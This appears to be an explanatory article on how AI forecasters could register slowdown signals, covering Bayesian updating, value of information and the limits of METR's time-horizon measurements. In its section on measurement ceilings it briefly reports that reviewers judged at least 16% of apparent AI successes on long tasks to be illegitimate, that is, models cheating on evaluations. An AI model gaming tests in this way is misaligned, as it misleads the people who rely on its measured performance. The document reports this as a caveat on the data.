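# Do AI forecasters say in advance what would show progress slowing down?

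## What forecasters predict and what would count as a slowdown

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability and what will then happen to economies and societies. They include academics, employees of AI companies, policy analysts, professional forecasters and small research groups. Their methods include surveying experts, running prediction markets, projecting the growth of computing power and writing scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 story in which AI systems take over the work of AI research.

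Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The median date for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Metaculus defines AGI more leniently than many others do, but surveys and computing-power models have also shifted towards earlier dates. Individual forecasters do sometimes move their dates later, but it is less clear whether they say beforehand what would make them do so.

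### Timelines, impacts and the shape of a forecast

A timeline forecast is about when a capability will arrive, while an impact forecast is about its effects on output, jobs or revenue. Sarma and colleagues illustrate the difference with an AI researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be correct, because a capability can exist in a laboratory long before firms reorganise around it. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster than electric motors did (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the gap for AI may not be as long, but some gap is likely.

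The same survey can produce both fast and slow forecasts. AI researchers polled in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, their median was 2116. Some of that 69-year difference comes from how the questions were worded rather than from considered views about deployment, which is a reason to check exactly what forecasters were asked before calling a forecast fast or slow.

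Forecasts also differ in whether they give a single value or a probability distribution. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a single date in October 2025 when he described AGI as "a decade away". In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a distribution for the length of software task that AI would be able to complete about half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Cotra later recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the median was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of a result below about 15 hours and a one in five chance of a result above about 40.

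Those outer numbers help readers recognize a slowdown. A year-end figure of 14 hours would have disappointed Cotra mildly, and one of 6 hours severely. If the forecast had been only "24 hours", readers could not have told whether 14 was a miss. But by early March the best estimate had already risen from about 5 hours to about 12, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. Many published dates are medians of a distribution, so "mid-2028" often means only that the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before then as after.

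### Signals in both directions

A slowdown signal is an observation that should lead a forecaster to expect later or smaller AI advances, while an acceleration signal should lead them to expect earlier or larger ones. A stall is an extreme slowdown, with almost no progress. A registered signal is a signal of either kind that the forecaster publishes before anyone knows the outcome, with a named measure, a threshold and a date.

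Signals of acceleration are easy to find. Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise officials to set concrete triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Either event, they write, would force a revision of the assumptions behind longer timelines. The second example has a rough measure and a threshold, but no date. An equivalent trigger for a slowdown would be the share still being below a stated level by a stated year, which would force a revision of the assumptions behind shorter timelines. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that a long stagnation is possible and would change the strategic picture, but they choose not to explore it in detail.

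### Four things people call a slowdown

Sarma and colleagues list five conditions that could cause another "AI winter", a period when research advances largely stop: a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and government regulation. These conditions would not all slow the same thing. "Slowdown" can mean at least four different events, and each is relevant to a different forecast.

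The most direct sign of a slowdown would be shrinking capability gains, where each year's new models improve on the last year's by less than before. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that progress through 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Shrinking gains would immediately count against early timeline forecasts. They would count less against near-term impact forecasts, since businesses might spend years putting existing models' capabilities to use.

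The first sign of a slowdown may be a shortage of computing power, data, energy or money, which could appear before the models that would have used them were due. Such a shortage matters most to forecasters who derive their dates by projecting computing power. It is weaker evidence for other forecasters, because computing power is necessary for capability but does not guarantee it, and better algorithms can make up for some of a shortfall. A forecaster who extrapolates test results could reasonably wait to see whether the results weaken.

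Adoption may lag behind capability even while both grow. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. Over half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Slow adoption is a problem for forecasts of AI's impact, but it has little direct bearing on when a capability will first exist. Flat productivity statistics in 2028 would not contradict a forecast of AGI in 2030. Slow adoption could still affect capabilities indirectly, because if customers do not pay, investors may stop funding data centres, which would later slow the growth of inputs.

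A pause differs from all of these because people choose it, or a law imposes it. In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They made the forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). If governments halted frontier training early in 2027 and the milestone did not arrive, that condition would have failed and the forecast could not be scored. The forecasters urge such a pause in the same article.

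An unconditional forecast has to include the chance of a pause. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date without a pause, and puts the chance of a pause long enough to prevent it at 25%. The unconditional probability is then 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%. If a pause becomes more likely, the forecaster should lower the 45% but not the 60%. If a forecast is conditional on there being no pause but doesn't define one, the forecaster can use almost any delay at any company to excuse a miss.

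### Time horizon and doubling time

To tell whether capability gains are shrinking, forecasters need a way to measure them. Many use the time horizon, which is estimated by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it lacks reliable human times it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h*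 is the 50% time horizon, a curve of this kind has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the formula gives exactly 50%. The 80% horizon is always shorter: with β equal to 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon is based on how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 worked unattended; AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. It also doesn't cover all work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so the fair comparison is with a freelancer new to the project, not an employee who knows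 it well.

The doubling time is the number of months the horizon takes to double. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, put it at about seven months since 2019, possibly less since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubles every seven months and about 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

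Suppose the best model has a two-hour horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, the best model a year later will have a horizon of 16 hours. If it doubles every twelve months, the best model will reach four hours. The second case is a sharp slowdown compared with the first, even though AI would still have improved and newspapers would no doubt have reported new records. In a stall, the horizon would still be near two hours.

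The doubling time is a more reliable basis for thresholds than the time horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time also has a weakness, because multiplying the horizon by the same factor need not be equally hard at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's leading models are far past 30 minutes, so this problem affects comparisons between them less than comparisons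 with the early years of the trend, which many forecasters use as their baseline.

### Five questions to ask of a forecast

Whether a forecaster has really named a slowdown signal comes down to five questions.

1. Does the forecaster name an observable measure? "Progress" is not one. METR's 50% time horizon is, and so is a company's reported revenue.
2. Is there a threshold? Without one, a forecaster can read almost any result as good enough.
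3. Is there a date? A signal with no deadline can never fail to appear; it is just not here yet.
4. How much would the forecast change? In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its director Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a shorter estimated doubling time, down from 5.5 months to 4, as one of several reasons. That is a clear statement of size, though it came with the new evidence and not before it, and it does not separate the effect of the doubling time from the rest.
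5. Who decides whether the signal occurred? Measures change. METR revised its task suite in January 2026, and the new version showed a faster trend than the old one, so two honest people using different versions could disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed.

Two hypothetical forecasters both put their median forecast for the Automated Coder at the end of 2028. One tells an interviewer, "if progress stalls I will reconsider". The other publishes a registered signal on 1 January 2027.

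| Question | "If progress stalls I will reconsider" | Registered signal |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | None: test scores, sales and new products would all qualify | Doubling time of METR's 50% time horizon, fitted to the leading models released in 2027 |
| Threshold | None: "stalls" could mean no growth, or less than hoped | Longer than seven months |
| Date | None | Models released by 31 December 2027; verdict by 31 March 2028 |
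| Size of change | "Reconsider" is compatible with no change | Median moves from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030 |
| Who decides | The forecaster, after seeing the result | A named statistician at another institution, using METR's published data |

The first forecaster is probably sincere. But if a critic pointed to a bad year, the forecaster could answer that it was not a stall, and the original remark would give no way to decide who was right.

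The second forecaster's threshold is METR's original estimate of the doubling time, nearly twice the current one. The wide margin is sensible, because a single year yields few leading models and the fitted trend will be noisy. It would help to add that the signal counts as undecided if METR publishes too few results, since METR warns that it may skip some releases. The signal should also lapse if a law or an agreement halts frontier training for, say, three months or more, because a pause would lengthen the doubling time for reasons unrelated to how hard further progress is. The numbers might still be badly chosen. Perhaps a return to seven months should move the median by four years instead of two, but critics can now argue about that before the result comes in.

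## Why evidence must be able to move a forecast in both directions

The registered signal in the table above is incomplete. Its author promises a later date for the Automated Coder if the doubling time turns out too long, but does not say what happens if it turns out short. If one result would move a forecast later, the opposite result must move it earlier, at least a little, and probability theory determines how the two changes relate.

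### The rule and what follows from it

Let H be the claim a forecaster cares about, such as "the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2028", and let E be something the forecaster might observe before then. H can come true together with E or without it, so its probability is the sum of two parts:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

Here P(H|E) is the probability the forecaster would give H after seeing E. The left side is today's forecast, and the right side is the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is. AI forecasters usually call this elementary identity "conservation of expected evidence", after *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI.

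Because P(E) and P(not E) add up to 1, the same equation can be rearranged:

P(E) × [P(H|E) − P(H)] = P(not E) × [P(H) − P(H|not E)]

If seeing E would raise the forecast, the left side is positive. The right side must then be positive too, which means that failing to see E must lower the forecast. The only exception is a forecaster who is already certain whether E will happen.

Every acceleration signal with a date implies a slowdown signal, whether or not the forecaster writes it down. Someone who says "if AI completes multiweek software projects by the end of 2027, I will expect AGI sooner" is also committed to expecting it later if 2027 ends without such projects. This holds only for signals with a date, and the triggers in the RAND review had none.

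*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives a numerical example. A forecaster sees a 25% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. A question that will be settled sooner has a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A yes would lower the forecaster's estimate of catastrophe to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%.

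- Expected movement down: 0.2 × (25 − 6.2) = 0.2 × 18.8 = 3.76 points
- Expected movement up: 0.8 × (29.7 − 25) = 0.8 × 4.7 = 3.76 points

There is a four-in-five chance that the answer is no, which should worry the forecaster more and raise their estimate from 25% to almost 30%. They would probably still describe this as a question that could reassure them. If the answer is no and they stay at 25%, they have made a mistake that few readers would notice.

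How far a forecast should fall when E doesn't happen depends on how strongly the forecaster expected E. Suppose a forecaster's estimate is 40%, they are 90% sure E will happen, and seeing it would raise their estimate to only 42%. If E doesn't happen, the estimate must drop to 22%. The drop is nine times the rise because E was nine times as likely to happen as not. If they had given E only a 10% chance, the same two-point rise would imply a drop of about a fifth of a point. The best place to look for a forecaster's slowdown signals is therefore among the events they confidently expect soon, because the absence of an event nobody expected, however dramatic, is very weak evidence.

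Yudkowsky illustrates the opposite habit with a complaint from 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches. If an accused woman was afraid in prison, her judges took her fear as proof of guilt. If she was calm, they took that as proof too, because they believed witches put on a bold front. Each inference can sound sensible on its own. People can make the same mistake when arguing about AI. A forecaster with early dates might treat a burst of new models as evidence of fast progress, and a lull as evidence that companies are keeping their best models to themselves. A sceptic might dismiss high test scores because the tests are too easy, but treat low scores as proof that the technology has reached its limits. Either could be right about a particular year, but they need to choose their interpretation before they see the result.

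The rule doesn't require a forecaster to lengthen the forecast after every outcome other than E. "Not E" usually covers many outcomes, and a few of them may still suggest fast progress. If the threshold is a tenfold rise in the time horizon and the actual rise is ninefold, a forecaster might reasonably not lengthen the forecast. The other outcomes below the threshold would then have to lengthen it by more.

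Forecasters who can tell which way their forecasts will move, on average, should therefore move them now. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable Updating about AI Risk*, describes people who become much more worried about AI each time a better model comes out. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they had foreseen both the model and their reaction, they should have been more worried already. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) gives a short general proof. One of its readers suggested the example of the planning fallacy, in which people schedule projects as if nothing will go wrong, though if asked they would say that something probably will. Similarly, a forecaster who believes that almost any news about data centres would make their predicted dates later should move those dates later now.

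A participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues caught this error in their own forecast. They had estimated a roughly 50% chance of changing their forecast over the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. They then realized that the forecast might be too low and decided to raise it tenfold.

### Rare breakthroughs and quiet months

Timelines often involve a small chance of dramatic news and a large chance of no news. For example, a forecaster might believe on 1 January 2027 that the Automated Coder milestone needs one more breakthrough, such as a way for models to keep learning on the job. They give the breakthrough a 5% chance of happening in any month and expect the milestone two years after it. At 5% a month the average wait for the breakthrough is 20 months, so the average date for the milestone is 44 months away, at the end of August 2030.

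If the breakthrough comes in January, the forecast date moves 19 months earlier, to the end of January 2029. If it doesn't, the average wait is still 20 months but starts a month later, so the date slips to the end of September 2030. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes balance, since 0.05 × 19 months and 0.95 × 1 month both equal 0.95 months.

The chance of twelve quiet months in a row is 54%. If that happens, the forecast date should have moved to August 2031 by the end of 2027, a year later than it was at the start, even though nothing newsworthy has happened.

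Now suppose the forecaster never records the quiet months, so the published date is still August 2030 when the breakthrough arrives in January 2028. The forecaster then brings the date forward by the planned 19 months, to January 2029. The correct date is January 2030, two years after the breakthrough, so the forecast is a year too early because the forecaster skipped twelve one-month changes.

The balance holds exactly for probabilities and for average dates. Medians, which many forecasters publish, need not balance this way, although in this example the median also slips by a month for every quiet month. How far a forecast should slip depends on how likely news was. If every leading company has said that its next model will come out in the autumn, forecasters learn almost nothing from a quiet August. The pattern reverses for someone who thinks progress will probably continue but might stall.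 Each month without a stall should bring their date slightly closer, and a stall would push it far back.

Deadlines make these small changes easier to see. In the example, the chance of a breakthrough during 2027 starts at 46% and falls to 26% after six quiet months. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, notes that people on forecasting platforms routinely lower their probabilities on such questions simply because time has passed. A forecaster who publishes only an expected date has no deadline to prompt an update and no new event to write about. If they round dates to the nearest half-year, a change of one month also disappears.

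People also differ in how readily they revise an estimate. In an experiment in Britt Lab's *How Do We Update Our Probability Estimates* (2024), many participants adjusted their estimates in occasional steps. Some changed them on almost every trial and others rarely, and the effort of reporting a change could not fully explain the difference. But people do not always neglect weak evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Perhaps it matters whether people notice the signal. Participants in an experiment are shown each one, but it is easy to overlook a month without a breakthrough as evidence.

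### Evidence that both sides expect

The rule fixes the balance between the two movements but not how large they are. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one view is right divided by its probability if the other view is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is simplest in terms of odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false):

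odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) give the example of a person who thinks a claim is 20% likely, or odds of 1 to 4. A signal that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%, while a signal that is four times as likely if the claim is false lowers them to 1 to 16, or about 6%.

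Suppose an observer is undecided between two views of 2027. On the fast view, METR's time horizon grows about eightfold over the year, and on the slow view it only doubles, so fourfold growth is a natural dividing line. The table's probabilities are invented, but they allow for noise in the measurements.

| Observation in 2027 | Chance on the fast view | Chance on the slow view | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the fast view, starting at 50% |
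|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some model sets a new record | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| No model sets a new record | 1% | 3% | 0.33 | 25% |
| The horizon grows at least fourfold | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| The horizon grows less than fourfold | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 18% |

A new record would get the most press coverage, but it should move the observer's forecast by only half a point, because AI keeps improving under the slow view too. If a record were equally likely under both views, the ratio would be 1 and the forecast would not move. The same applies to evidence that sceptics like. A chatbot's silly mistake is not evidence of slow progress if forecasters with early dates also expect such mistakes from today's models.

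The hard part is getting each side to commit to its probabilities. Suppose the horizon grows fivefold, and people who hold the slow view then say they had always thought fourfold growth was 60% likely. The ratio falls from 8 to 1.3, which removes most of the evidence for the fast view. People who hold the fast view could do the same after a disappointing year by saying they had always expected uneven progress.

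### How much a signal is worth

Nobody can track every possible signal, so forecasters need a way to compare them before the results come in. Rosenberg and colleagues use the value of information, which is how far, on average, the answer to a question would move a forecast. In the notation used above, their measure is

VOI = P(E) × D(P(H|E), P(H)) + P(not E) × D(P(H|not E), P(H))

where

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

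D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the new probability q equals the old probability p, and it grows as they move apart. A common score for forecasters is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If q is right, D is how much a forecaster should expect that score to improve by switching from p to q.

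Rosenberg and colleagues put a question's value in context by dividing it by the largest value possible, which is what the forecaster would gain from learning whether H itself comes true: −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p). In one of their examples, a forecaster gives H a 20% chance and considers a question that has a 35% chance of resolving yes. A yes would move the forecast to 28%, and a no would move it to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, the question's value is 0.0045, or 2.08% of the maximum, which matches their published figures.

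They chose logarithms because many of their participants gave very low probabilities, and they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. In the raw formula, D is still about nine times as large for the second change. Dividing by the maximum gives the first change the higher score, because a forecaster at 0.1% has so little uncertainty to lose.

The question that could move a forecaster from 25% to 6.2% has a value of about 0.013, or 5% of the maximum. One answer would cut the forecast by three quarters, but the most likely answer changes it very little, so on average the question removes only about a twentieth of the forecaster's uncertainty. In the table of invented probabilities, asking whether the horizon will grow at least fourfold is worth about 40% of the maximum, while asking whether any model will set a record is worth about 0.4%. A year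 with no records would be striking, but a forecaster who names it as their slowdown signal will almost certainly learn nothing from the answer.

The value of information depends on the forecaster's own estimate of how likely E is, which may be badly wrong, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate it using the opposing camp's estimate. If the result is much higher, the opponents are in effect predicting that the forecaster will be surprised, and the two sides could bet on E.

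### Testing a series of forecasts for drift

Outsiders can also use conservation of expected evidence to check a forecaster's record. If today's probability is the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, then over many forecasts the changes should average about zero. The simplest test for drift is to calculate that average and see whether it is further from zero than chance would explain.

Augenblick and Rabin add a test that compares how much people change their minds with how much they learn. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

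In their example, a person watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a movement of 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

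Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters, who had estimated the chances of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. They found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify. But this test mainly detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%. The simple average is better for finding a steady drift towards one outcome.

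Both tests need far more data than an AI forecaster is likely to produce. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their test only when total movement is at least 3. A change of five percentage points contributes 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, so reaching 3 would take 1,200 such changes. One person revising one probability by that much every quarter would need 300 years.

Forecasts of dates are even harder to check. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without some information about how uncertain a person was, any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from someone perfectly rational. A two-year shift in the expected date is alarming if the forecaster claimed to know the date to within six months, but ordinary if their range ran from 2027 to 2060. Forecasters who want others to check them this way have to publish their range along with the date.

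A forecaster who reasons well can still revise a forecast in the same direction several times in a row. The average of the possible future forecasts has to match the present one, but there can be a large chance of a small move one way and a small chance of a large move the other way. Lewis imagines a forecaster who gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election a few months before the vote. Good news for Macron might raise that to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. For these to balance, good news has to be twice as likely as bad, so the most likely record is a series of small increases. Lewis therefore shows that people go too far when they treat one-way revisions as a sign of bad reasoning. Lewis recounts that Yudkowsky, for example, has mocked those who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions".

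Similarly, a forecaster may be waiting for a breakthrough that has a 5% chance of arriving each month. There is a 16% chance that it won't arrive within three years, and during that time the forecaster's expected date should move back by a month every month. A critic would see 36 revisions in the same direction and suspect wishful thinking, even though the revisions were correct and the forecaster was just unlucky.

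Adding more forecasters helps less than it seems to. If six forecasters were all waiting for the same breakthrough, a delay would push back all six of their predicted dates, and their records would amount to little more than one observation. The same caution applies to the large shift towards earlier dates in the Metaculus median for AGI. The forecasters may well have been too slow to react, but the shift comes from a single question, answered by people who were watching the same news.

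A shift in the consensus towards a forecaster's position is also weak evidence of foresight. Lewis gives the example of ten questions on which the consensus is 90% and is well calibrated, so nine of the ten events happen. An overconfident forecaster who says 99% every time will see the consensus move their way on nine of the questions, but will still score worse overall than the consensus because of the tenth. Lewis argues that it takes a record across many questions to tell slow updating from bad luck, or foresight from overconfidence.

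Few AI forecasters have such a record on long-range questions, but a registered signal lets readers make a narrower check. If a forecaster wrote that a quiet year would make the predicted date twelve months later, and the date hasn't moved after a quiet year, that one case is enough to show that the forecaster didn't follow the stated rule.

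## How a slowdown would show in the data, and how soon

Readers can hold a forecaster to a promise about slow years only if they can tell a slow year from a fast one. That is hard because AI companies release leading models only a few times a year, the tests are noisy, and testers replace them when models score too high for the tests to measure further progress. A real slowdown could go unnoticed for a year or more, and a gap between releases could be mistaken for a slowdown.

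### The time horizon

A slowdown would appear on METR's chart as a longer doubling time, and several groups have estimated the current one. In January, METR (2026) released a revised test, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the estimate after the correction. An outside reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fits a different statistical model to METR's results. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a separate coding benchmark and has language models estimate how long each task would take a person.

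| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| METR, first version | Since 2023 | 5.4 (4.2–6.9) |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 4.3 (3.5–5.3) |
| The same after the March correction (Metavert) | Since 2023 | 4.2 (3.4–5.2) |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 2.9 (no interval given) |
| Outside reanalysis | METR's data | 4.3 (3.7–5.1) |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | June 2023 to February 2026 | About 5 |

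Faisal's November 2026 figure of 3.6 months is within the range of these estimates. The choice of starting year matters about as much as the statistical uncertainty, so a threshold such as "longer than five months" means little unless the forecaster says which models the fit includes.

A long fitting period can also hide a slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubled every four months from the start of 2023 to the end of 2026, then every eight months throughout 2027. A single line fitted through all five years would give a doubling time of 4.2 months, barely longer than the original four. To detect the slowdown, a forecaster has to fit the models released in 2027 separately, which leaves very few data points.

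### How many releases it takes

Suppose the doubling time changes from four months to eight on 1 January.

| Months since the change | Doublings at the old pace | Doublings at the new pace | Ratio between the two horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 18 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 4.8 |

METR's measurements of single models are too imprecise to show the early gaps, so six months into the slowdown, one model's result would be compatible with either path. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, the first version of the test gave a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) asked readers to take those error bars literally. Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks, narrowed the interval to between 2.8 and 12.2 hours, though its upper end is still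 4.3 times its lower end. The estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, but Cotra gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12.

Several models together can do better. The two intervals correspond to standard errors of about 0.54 doublings for Opus 4.5 (with the newer test) and 0.93 for Opus 4.6. The two paths differ by 1/4 − 1/8 = 0.125 doublings a month. To choose between them with a 5% risk of error each way, an analyst needs roughly

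0.125 × √(*t*₁² + *t*₂² + …) ≥ 3.29 × standard error

where each *t* is the number of months between the change and one model's release. METR's new version included 11 record-setting models between early 2023 and late 2025, or about one every three months. At that rate, telling the paths apart takes four releases (12 months) if the measurements are as precise as the one for Opus 4.5, and six releases (18 months) if they are only as precise as the one for Opus 4.6.

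This estimate is too pessimistic because it treats the errors as independent. Every model attempts the same tasks, so if METR has overstated the length of the long ones, neighbouring models will all look too good, and the slope between their horizons will change less than the horizons themselves. That is probably why ErnestScribbler found the doubling time much more robust than the horizons. But ErnestScribbler also says METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the doubling time, and the public data cannot rule this out.

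The estimate is also too optimistic because it assumes that the analyst knows when the slowdown began and what the horizon was then. It also ignores that some releases are better for their date than others. Detecting even a halving of the pace therefore seems likely to take at least about a year, and a milder slowdown would take longer.

### Ceilings and new versions

All of this assumes that the test can still measure the models. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of those tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of the 31. In early September its log showed no new model since 8 May, and several models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had no published horizon. METR's chart would therefore not have shown a slowdown that summer.

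On an ordinary benchmark, a ceiling makes progress look slower than it is, because a model that already scores 95% has only five points left to gain. Errors in the time horizon can instead make progress look faster. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that when experts estimate a task's length without timing anyone, about a fifth of the estimates are off by more than a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimates are therefore likely to be shorter than estimated, which inflates the horizons of the models that solve them. METR suggests that correcting for this might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Cheating also inflates the horizons. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

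Near the ceiling, a model's horizon also depends on details that have little to do with how good it is at long tasks. METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed performance was better, because removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper. When METR instead left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. That drop is about three quarters of a doubling, as large as the gap that six months of progress at half speed would produce.

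Adding longer tasks to a test raises the highest time horizon it can measure, but it also changes the estimates for models already tested. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened by a fifth, mostly because the tasks were different. METR considers the new set better but acknowledges that it probably measures a slightly different trend.

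*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined this change in an audit of the public evidence on AI progress up to 12 August 2026. Seven models had results under both versions. On a scale of doublings, the slope relating new results to old was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a model one doubling ahead of another on the old test was about 1.2 doublings ahead on the new one.

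Stretching of this kind could completely hide a modest slowdown. If the doubling time on the old test had lengthened from 4 months to 4.8 just as METR switched tests, the new test would still have shown 4 months. Switching to a test that compressed the differences would have made steady progress look like a slowdown. The size of the stretch is uncertain, and Costa calculates that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models measured on both versions.

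METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, when an update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On one new task, models had to design tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody knows how much worse last year's models would have done on these new kinds of task, so the weak results are not evidence of a slowdown. But a future trend line that combines old results on coding with new results on judgment could flatten just because the tasks changed.

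There are few other sources to check METR's results against. Costa's audit covers 62 AI systems and 71 substantive quantitative findings, of which 52 (73.2%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. Allowing for the unequal shares, Costa estimates that the whole record is equivalent to fewer than two equally weighted sources. Costa selected the sample to try to relate computing power to capability, so the percentages do not describe AI evaluation in general. Still, many forecasts rely on METR's programme, and an error in its tasks would affect all of them.

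### Combined indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index is less limited by the ceiling of any one test because it combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Harder tests can measure progress after models master the easier ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported on 1 September 2026 that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It put the rate for earlier models at 6 points a year. On this measure, a slowdown would mean the annual rise falling back towards 6 points.

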